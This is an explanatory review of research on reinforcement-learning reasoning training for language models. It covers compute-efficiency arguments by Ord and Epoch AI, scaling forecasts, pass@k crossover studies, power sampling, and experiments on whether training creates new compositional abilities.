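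Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, longer thinking is often cheaper than more training. It suggests that Ord understates the value of inference compute, because he mostly leaves out methods such as generating several answers and keeping the best. But it adds that reasoning training lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute, including many of the long software tasks that the evaluation group METR uses. These tasks take many steps, so a model still needs long outputs to complete them.

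### Few bits per unit of compute

Ord offers a possible reason for the poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published. His argument concerns how much a model can learn from each token it processes in training, measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, about 11 of those bits are left to learn. Late in pretraining, when it can predict much of the text from context, about 3 are left. In reasoning training, the model writes a whole answer and then gets only a pass or fail result, which provides at most one bit. If the answer is 10,000 tokens long, that is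 at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, it is about three million times less.

The average result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is a predictable failure.

Ord lists several reasons for caution. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A developer can give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or a fail. Some bits are also more useful to a model than others, so learning whether a proof worked helps it more than learning the exact wording of a careless internet comment.

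This argument is also hard to apply to the o1 charts. If reasoning training were less efficient by a constant factor, its curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic axis but keep the same slope. The slope flattens only if the inefficiency gets worse as training goes on, which can happen when answers grow longer. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, the total number of tokens rises with the square of the steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in steps, its slope against compute is then half what it would have been with answers of constant length. The low information rate could explain part of Ord's result in this way, but only for training runs in which the answers keep growing.

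Ord guesses that the shortage of information mainly limits how broadly a model improves. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose in advance, so a model that improves on one test tends to improve on many. Reasoning training can greatly improve a model on the tasks a developer selects, but he expects smaller gains elsewhere. Tan and colleagues found weak transfer from maths to other subjects, which fits this guess.

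### The end of cheap growth

Reasoning training was worthwhile at first despite its poor returns, because it added little to the compute used for pretraining. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute. Increasing reasoning training from 0.01 to 0.1 units raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10, or 9%, for a gain that would otherwise require answers three times as long. Increasing it from 1 to 10 units raises the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than nine. Ord argues that xAI was already using equal compute for the two stages by July 2025, when a chart in its launch video for Grok 4 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

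Ord also estimates how much more reasoning training it would take to match the progress from one GPT generation to the next. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates by Andy Jones and Epoch AI suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute gives the same benefit as 100 times more training compute. By Ord's rule, a tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in reasoning training, so one more generation would take a million times more reasoning training compute. He calculates that for Grok 4 this would mean replacing each of xAI's 200,000 GPUs with five data centres the size of the one that housed them, and using five years of the world's electricity.

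This calculation multiplies uncertain exponents, so modest errors in them change the answer greatly. The million is 100 raised to the power of 1.5 × 2, but if the two factors were 1.2 and 1.5, the result would be about 4,000. Jones also derived his estimate from programs that play board games, and the trade-off between training and inference may differ for language models. The total cost calculation is much more reliable because it requires no assumption about how fast performance rises.

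In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase. In the November version he allowed for "another jump or two", from increases of 10 or 100 times. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum exchange hosted by Toby Tremlett, he estimated that the leading companies could scale up reasoning training about ten times before it matched pretraining. He thought they could then scale it another ten times, since OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a pretraining run ten times larger. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 and thought the boost to AI progress from adding compute would roughly halve. He also said that a new way of using compute might replace the present ones.

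Ord commented on a draft of Epoch AI's reply, but his comments in the thread do not answer it point by point. They still narrow the disagreement, because a slowdown that starts in 2027 and preserves half the benefit of scaling is a milder forecast than the end of scaling.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Ord's concern about cost is that inference has to be paid for with every use. Epoch AI replies that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that prices generally fall five to ten times per year.

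Costs are falling for several reasons. Developers can train small models on the output of large ones and train models to reason more briefly. Better software and newer chips also lower the cost of each token. If the first AI system able to do a certain job costs $50,000 to run, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, since very small models may never be capable enough for general work. Small models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the measured fall in cost may be exaggerated.

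On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about one ninth of the tokens. By Ord's exchange rate, a saving that large would require some 70 times more reasoning training. OpenAI may have increased its training by that much in eight months, but better methods or a stronger base model could also explain much of the saving. Either way, the models had become considerably better at a given length of reasoning.

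Users who want the best model available may pay more each year, even though the price of last year's ability falls sharply. Ord's argument is mainly about the cost of using the best model. Epoch AI accepts that these initial costs can be high, but expects them to be temporary for any particular task.

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models need fewer tokens to reach an answer. They gave five models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, four simple tasks of adjustable difficulty, such as adding a list of numbers or checking that brackets match. When they answered correctly, the larger models did not use systematically fewer tokens. They did stay accurate on longer lists, although the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with length. In the addition task, doubling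 the number of parameters increased the length a model could handle by a factor of about 1.6.

All five were small models from two families that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the much larger R1, so the result may not carry over to models that went through reasoning training themselves. *When2Think* (2026) reports a different pattern for the Olmo-3 models. On a set of school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than the 32-billion-parameter model and got fewer answers right. At both sizes, the models that had gone through reinforcement learning wrote more than those trained only on worked examples, which fits Ord's account of where the gains come from.

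### You's forecast

In May 2025, before Ord's essays, Josh You of Epoch AI had reached a related conclusion by considering only how fast the compute for reasoning training could grow, not the returns to it. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 had taken OpenAI only four months. If developers kept up that pace, they would soon be using as much compute for reasoning training as for the largest training runs of any kind. After that, reasoning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold per year, and a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

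Developers had disclosed little that You could use to estimate when this would happen. One estimate put R1's reasoning training at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of the compute used for its pretraining. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had used about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, and Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning had used less than 0.01%. The largest training runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Starting from the R1 estimate, reasoning training would have to grow about 170-fold to reach that level. At a tenfold increase every three to five months, this would take seven to eleven months, so You expected reasoning training to catch up by 2026.

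The estimate for R1 was probably too high, since Khatri and colleagues reported a share for R1-Zero that was about a fifth as large. But starting from the lower figure delays the forecast meeting point by only about three months, because growth is fast enough to make up a factor of five in that time.

Josh You named other possible obstacles. Developers might run out of suitable problems, or find that training on maths and code did little for other kinds of work. They might also need many trial runs for each successful one, so that the final run used only a small share of the total compute. Epoch AI later found that final training runs used less than half of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, which included the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. But he also noted that models might keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed, if most of their progress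 had come from better data and algorithms.

### What developers have disclosed since

The Grok 4 chart appeared two months after You's forecast, and it suggests that xAI's reinforcement learning compute matched its pretraining compute even sooner than he expected. The next clear disclosure came from Cursor, which trains its own models for its programming tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company increased reinforcement learning 20-fold over the previous version while keeping the same pretrained model. Composer 1.5's post-training (all training after pretraining) used more compute than its pretraining. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for the later Composer 2.5 went to additional training and reinforcement learning.

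These figures are less representative than they look. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an openly available base model, so another company had paid for the pretraining. The 85% also includes training other than reinforcement learning. Still, they show that a developer found it worthwhile to keep spending well past the point where Ord expected further gains to become expensive.

These comparisons also depend on whether compute is measured by cost or by FLOP. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer that uses equal GPU-hours for the two, at equal cost, performs half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

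Less is public about the largest companies. In late 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not yet reached equal spending but were probably close. In December 2026 Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. That total does not show how much compute went to reasoning training. But it is no higher than You's May 2025 figure for the frontier, which suggests that Anthropic's progress in 2026 depended heavily on using compute better. This supports Epoch AI's point about algorithms over a forecast based only on the amount of compute.

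Reasoning training is no longer a cheap extra. Lambert says the full training that leading companies do after pretraining is becoming unaffordable for outsiders, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

Ord's numbers also imply how much compute a developer should devote to reasoning training. By his exchange rates, a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth three times as much as a tenfold increase in reasoning training, and a tenfold increase in inference is worth twice as much. When gains are log-linear, the best plan is to divide compute in the same proportions, and in the discussion thread Ord suggests a ratio of about 3:1:2 for pretraining, reasoning training and inference. A developer that followed this ratio would use a third as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining, whatever its total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds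 instead, in experiments with small models, that extra compute is better used on pretraining when the budget is small, and that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the budget. If this also holds for large models, using as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining could be the right choice for a company with enough of it.

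## The view that reasoning training makes existing abilities more reliable

On this view, reasoning training teaches a model to do consistently what its base model already did occasionally. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that the gains would then level off at a limit set by the quality of pretraining, and that better ways of sampling from the base model might achieve much the same gains. The main evidence comes from giving a base model and its trained version many attempts at the same problems.

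### Many attempts at the same problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether trained models solve any problems that their base models cannot. They compared public models from before and after reasoning training, giving both the same prompts and limit on answer length. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six sets of problems. They also used three sets of programming problems and two sets of maths problems with images. Each model usually made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem.

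The trained models did better in a single attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues tested two trained models known for high scores on that competition. Those models led their base models by nearly 30 points in one attempt, but the base models still overtook them with more attempts.

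The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. They conclude that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, but the probability test covered only two problems, which is weak support for such a broad claim.

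They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 themselves on 2,000 maths problems. Six different algorithms gave similar results. A longer run with GRPO shows how the scores changed over time:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
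| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by three points. On MATH500, a separate set of 500 competition problems, pass@256 rose by a point before falling slightly below its starting level. These small losses are better evidence that training did little to expand the range of problems the model could solve than that it greatly narrowed that range.

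Even if training only makes existing abilities more reliable, it could still raise scores substantially. In the table, the model solved 28% of the held-out problems in one attempt after 450 training steps, while the base model could solve 69% of them within 256 attempts. If the trained model could reliably solve that 69% in one attempt, its score would more than double.

Yue and colleagues contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written answers. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. The distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, so it solved problems that the base model didn't solve within the budget. This shows that a small model can learn to solve new problems when it is given new solutions to imitate. It doesn't show how R1, which had itself gone through reasoning training,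 came to produce those solutions.

### How well the crossing holds up

Yue and colleagues reported the crossing in all their model families and test sets. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested it with stricter statistics, computing an error band for the whole difference between two curves. With 1,060 new competition problems and answers of up to 32,000 tokens, it confirmed a crossing for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, between 11 and 61 attempts for one and between 12 and 63 for the other. It found none for two 7-billion-parameter models. The crossing is therefore real but less general than Yue and colleagues thought.

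Other replications had similar results. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary reasoning training as a baseline for their own method, and pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 points. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model scored higher at 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* calls this result decisive, though it comes from a single checkpoint and an experiment that cost about three dollars. The more consistent finding is that ordinary reasoning training on small open models barely changes the score at large k.

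Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods, and suggested better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to improve on them. They left open whether far more training would give a model abilities that its base model lacks. Later studies of prolonged and curriculum training examine that question.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Two problems are enough to produce the crossing:

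| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The base model fails the second problem 98% of the time, but the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so with enough attempts it almost always solves both problems. The trained model solves the first problem almost at once and never solves the second, so its score cannot exceed 50%. The two curves cross at the fourth attempt, when the base model reaches 50.8%.

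Training for single-attempt success favours this exchange, because a gain of 45 points on one problem outweighs a loss of 2 on the other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use such two-problem sets to explain the curves of Yue and colleagues. They infer that training brought the model closer to always solving some problems and made it less likely to solve others.

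Pass@k at large k depends heavily on whether the trained model's success rate on problem 2 is zero or merely small. If the model still solved problem 2 on 0.1% of attempts, its overall pass@256 would be 61%, and its pass@4096 would be 99%. A fall in pass@256 may therefore mean that a solution has become rarer without disappearing.

### The reweighting argument

Supporters also have a theoretical reason to expect limited gains. Suppose that a developer rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its base. Let p0(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to some problem, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training then maximises

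average reward − β·KL(q, p0)

The KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p0(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the best possible q. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ, and at the maximum the derivative with respect to each q(y) is zero:

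R(y) − β·[log(q(y)/p0(y)) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for q(y), and gathering everything that is the same for all answers into one constant, gives

q(y) ∝ p0(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

Training of this kind reweights the base model's answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training multiplies the weight of every correct answer, and therefore the odds of success, by exp(1/β). This factor is about 148 when β is 0.2. A success rate of 1% then rises to 60%, a rate of one in a million rises only to about 0.015%, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

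The formula also explains why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. A rare correct answer overtakes a common wrong one once 1/β exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. If the wrong answer was 100 times as common, this happens when β falls below about 0.22. A small change in the penalty near that value can make the correct answer the usual one, even though the base model could already produce it. Li and Liu warn that such jumps are easy to mistake for new abilities.

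A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so Li and Liu ask what a model can produce within a realistic budget of samples and computation, which is what reach means here. The other half of the argument is that training cannot reward an answer the model never samples, so the model learns least from the problems that would extend its reach. At a success rate of one in a million, for example, only about one group of 16 samples in 62,500 would contain a correct answer.

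Yue and colleagues think pretraining both helps and hinders reasoning training. A model without it would have to search through all possible strings of text and would almost never earn a reward. But a pretrained model mostly writes the kinds of answer it has learned to write, and its unusual attempts tend to be nonsense, which training then discourages.

### Where the argument is weak

The formula assumes a penalty that holds the model close to its base, but this penalty may be weak or absent. Yue and colleagues left it out of their main training experiments. When they added it with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower. Taken at face value, a β of 0.001 would allow the weight of a correct answer to be multiplied by exp(1,000), a number with more than 400 digits, so the formula would place no practical limit on how far training could raise that weight. If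 the base model limits what such training can achieve, it must do so mainly by determining which answers are available to reward.

Reweighting also fails to explain the crossing. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the formula is applied to each problem separately, pass@k cannot fall for any k, because the probability of a correct answer never falls. In the two-problem example, the formula could not turn 2% into 0%.

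The problems must therefore be connected, probably through the interference that Cheng and colleagues observed, which arises because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that learning to solve some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to others, and it suggests this as the likely cause of falling pass@k. In an especially clear case from *ReSI-Math* (2026), further training on a single problem raised success from 11 out of 16 attempts to 16 out of 16, but lowered success on a related family of problems that the model had already mastered from 64 out of 64 to 23 out of 64.

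*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* finds that training can raise the success rate on some problems and lower it on others that started at the same rate. Most of the loss comes from a minority of solvable problems on which the trained model settles on a wrong answer, while success rates on other equally difficult problems rise several-fold. In controlled runs with 3,000 new problems and up to 4,096 attempts, GRPO did worse than the base model from about 200 attempts on. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, did better than the base model throughout.

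If training on some problems can harm performance on others through shared parameters, it can also help. So even if a correct answer is never sampled, and therefore never rewarded, it doesn't follow that the problem stays unsolved. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that takes five independent steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. The model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%, and would probably fail all of 128 attempts. If training on easier problems raises accuracy on each step to 70%, the success rate becomes 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the model can now sometimes solve the long problem without ever having been rewarded on it. Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and giving them chains of two to five operations. Accuracy on the individual steps strongly predicted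 accuracy on the chains.

How much learning carries over from one problem to another depends on which problems a developer combines. *POPE* (2026) reports that shared parameters allow transfer between related tasks, but that when easy problems are unrelated to hard ones, the model learns mostly from the easy ones and progress on the hard ones stalls. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that the fall in pass@128 came mainly from forgetting problems that the base model could solve. When training used only hard problems, pass@128 rose steadily on problems the base model had failed completely, though with enough training the model forgot easier ones and its pass@1 fell.

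### Gains and losses, problem by problem

A single pass@k score doesn't show this turnover, because ten newly solved problems cancel out ten lost ones. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted every question by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither had solved it at least once. They tested models on maths, science, programming, logic and factual questions. The models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in most of the larger maths comparisons, and 1,024 or 2,048 in most of the others.

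| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by trained model | Only by base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, which is the "leash" in the paper's title. This was true even of ProRL, whose developers had designed the training to run for a long time and keep exploring. But most models lost little. ProRL v2 lost about 7% of the questions its base model could solve, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost less than 1%. If the same model took the test twice, it would solve a few questions in only one run because it rarely gets them right, and gains and losses would be equal on average. Chance could easily explain 16 gains and 23 losses, but it cannot plausibly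 explain 48 gains and 175 losses.

The individual tasks differ more than the totals do. On a hard version of graph colouring, where neighbouring points must receive different colours, ProRL raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%. Both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts, so the gain was in reliability. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% in one attempt and the original model scored 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL was behind, with 30% against 40%. On a planning task called boxnet, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, with 49% against 35%. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may produce such gains by helping the model combine steps that it could already do unreliably, or by helping it put answers in the format that the checker expects, although they had already corrected many of the formatting errors before counting.

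They also compared reasoning training with supervised fine-tuning, using the same base model and the same set of maths problems. On Minerva, the reasoning-trained model scored 41% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model scored 36%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 67%, the base model 63% and the reasoning-trained model 55%. Supervised fine-tuning kept or widened the base model's coverage on all six test sets, while reasoning training narrowed it on four and widened it on two. This agrees with the distillation result of Yue and colleagues, and the comparison is fairer than theirs because both methods used the same problems.

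The losses grew as training continued. In one 300-step run, Wu and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the starting model on 675 olympiad problems. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After all 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61 relative to the starting model. On two harder sets, coverage rose at first, then fell below the starting level.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found the same pattern but interpreted it differently. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but by the twentieth pass through the data the model could no longer solve a number of them. On this account, a falling pass@256 reflects the net effect of gains and losses, so it does not prove that training taught the model nothing new. Reasoning training may have added abilities that the model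 later lost.

### Sharpening the base model without training it

If reasoning training only makes a model's existing answers more reliable, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve something similar. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing answers from a "power distribution", in which each answer's probability is proportional to p0(y)^α. They used α = 4, so an answer twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable. The method needs no rewards, training problems or program to check the results.

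Lowering the sampling temperature has a related effect, but it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model has three possible two-token answers: "ab" with probability 40%, and "ba" and "bb" with 30% each. The first token is "b" 60% of the time in ordinary sampling, and 84% of the time in low-temperature sampling with the same exponent of 4. The power distribution applies the exponent to complete answers instead, so "ab" becomes more likely and the first token is "a" 61% of the time. It favours tokens that lead to one likely continuation over tokens that lead to several less likely ones.

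Calculating the power distribution exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated it. Their program writes 192 tokens, picks a random point in the answer so far and rewrites everything from there. It then compares the old and new versions using the base model's probabilities, corrected for how likely each version was to be generated. It always keeps the new version if that version scores better, and sometimes keeps it otherwise. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next 192 tokens.

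The table compares single-attempt scores on MATH500, on the programming test HumanEval and on the science test GPQA Diamond:

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| with low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| with power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| after GRPO on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, base | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
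| with low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| with power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| after GRPO on maths | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling gave the Qwen model 87% of the improvement that GRPO did. Low temperature alone gave 67%, so much of the apparent benefit of training came from comparing it with a base model sampled at too high a temperature. Power sampling also beat GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k, which shows that answers can become more reliable without the loss of variety that training caused.

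The comparison is less favourable to power sampling than the programming scores suggest. GRPO had trained the models only on maths, so its results on HumanEval don't show what reinforcement learning on programming would have achieved. GRPO hardly improved Phi-3.5-mini even on maths, so it was a weak baseline for that model. Karan and Du also capped answers at 3,072 tokens, and those on MATH500 averaged 671 tokens after GRPO and 679 with power sampling. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training models to reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

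Power sampling would also need much more computation for long answers. At 679 tokens, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiple grows in proportion to length, so with the same settings it would be about 130 at 10,000 tokens. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) has since reduced the delay considerably by targeting the same distribution without the repeated rewriting.

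*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that reward training with a KL penalty would produce the power distribution if the reward were the base model's log-probability for its answer. Replacing R(y) with log p0(y) in the reweighting formula gives p0(y)^(1 + 1/β), so an exponent of 4 corresponds to a β of one third. Reasoning training differs in that a reward for correctness can make an unlikely but correct answer more probable, whereas power sampling makes it even less probable. Power sampling therefore works only where the base model's more probable answers are also more often correct, as they evidently were on these tests.

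Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, questioned why power sampling works. They trained the base model to match the power distribution directly, which brought it much closer to the target than the existing samplers get. If the distribution were the source of the gains, this should have helped at least as much as the samplers do. Instead, the improvements were erratic and depended on the model and the task. They conclude that the samplers succeed by picking out answers the base model already considers likely, and that following the power distribution faithfully matters little. This changes the explanation for Karan and Du's scores, but the scores are still evidence that ordinary sampling understates what a base model can do.

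## The view that reasoning training builds new abilities

Supporters of this view accept that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. But they argue that as a model improves on easier problems, it may begin to solve some harder ones, and training can then reward those correct answers too. Repeating this could let the model solve much harder problems than it could at the start.

The five-step problem that Wang and colleagues describe shows how this might work. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only about 4% of the time. If the developer writes out the first four steps, each answer has a 30% chance of being correct, so nearly every group contains a correct one. Once the model is reliable on the last step, the developer can leave it the last two, and so on until it solves the whole problem alone. Cai and colleagues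 describe earlier work, called reverse curriculum learning, that also starts the model from later parts of a solution.

This route can fail if the next problems are so much harder that the model still never solves one, or if the skills it learned on the easier problems don't help with them.

### Longer training on more kinds of task

Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) in 2025. They trained a model for longer than usual and on more kinds of task, and argued that this expands the model's reasoning abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL's gains on two-dimensional letter puzzles, which the base model did poorly on.

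Sun and colleagues also point out a weakness in this kind of evidence. When the training data mix many subjects, it is hard to tell which problems the model learned a new strategy from, or whether the strategy was new at all. Wu and colleagues also found that ProRL v2 lost far more questions than it gained, though it still outperformed its base model on the boxnet planning task. Prolonged training may therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve on particular tasks while narrowing it overall.

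### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment in which they knew what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts brackets around each letter. To work out func_15(func_16("aab")), the model must first apply func_16 to get "ab", then apply func_15 to get "«a»«b»".

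Yuan and colleagues first showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code for each function and collected its correct worked answers. They then removed the code from the questions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these answers, so that it learned to recall what each function does from its name alone. In the second stage, they divided the functions into two sets. They trained the model on one set, rewarding only a correct final string, and tested it on combinations from the other.

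| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Training on pairs also helped with longer combinations. Accuracy on combinations of four functions rose from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. The fine-tuned model in the last row trained on the same pairs but improved far less, so the benefit did not come from the training problems alone.

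The errors changed as well. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored that there was more than one function. After training on pairs, the model never made that mistake, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly. Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the answers.

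They then compared pass@k before and after training. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, much as Yue and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks. But on problems with five functions, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that benchmarks mixing easy and hard problems hide such gains, because the base model can already solve most of the easy ones with enough attempts.

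A growing lead shows that training increased what the model can solve within 1,024 attempts, but not that the starting model would never succeed. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%. The trained model's lead is about 1 percentage point with one attempt and 90 with 256, but only 37 with 10,000. Yuan and colleagues chose a limit of about 1,000 because more attempts would be impractical, and because almost any model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts.

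The experiment's starting point is also open to question. The model had just trained on 116,000 answers that each used a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored an ability Llama had before the experiment. Testing the original model on pairs of functions with the code visible would help settle this.

The ability carried over to another task, Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 95, 14 and 18 to make 99. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basics of both Countdown and the string functions, then gave it reinforcement learning only on strings. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems was 17% before reinforcement learning, about 20% after training on single string functions and 35% after training that included pairs. A model that had learned to combine string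 functions but had not learned Countdown's basics failed completely. The model therefore seems to have learned something general about combining steps, but it could use this only on tasks whose individual steps it already knew.

### When separate skills are enough

Yuan and colleagues conclude that training must include problems that require combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) supports this in mathematics. Models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed to carry these gains over to problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on individual skills did little for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

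Wang and colleagues found the opposite in their algebra experiment, where practice on single operations was enough. The results may differ because the models lacked different skills. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on a chain closely followed the product of the accuracies on its steps, so the models probably already knew how to link steps. Yuan and colleagues' model reached about 90% on single functions. If it had been able to link them, it should have scored roughly 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, on pairs, but it scored below 25%, and more practice on single functions could not close that gap.

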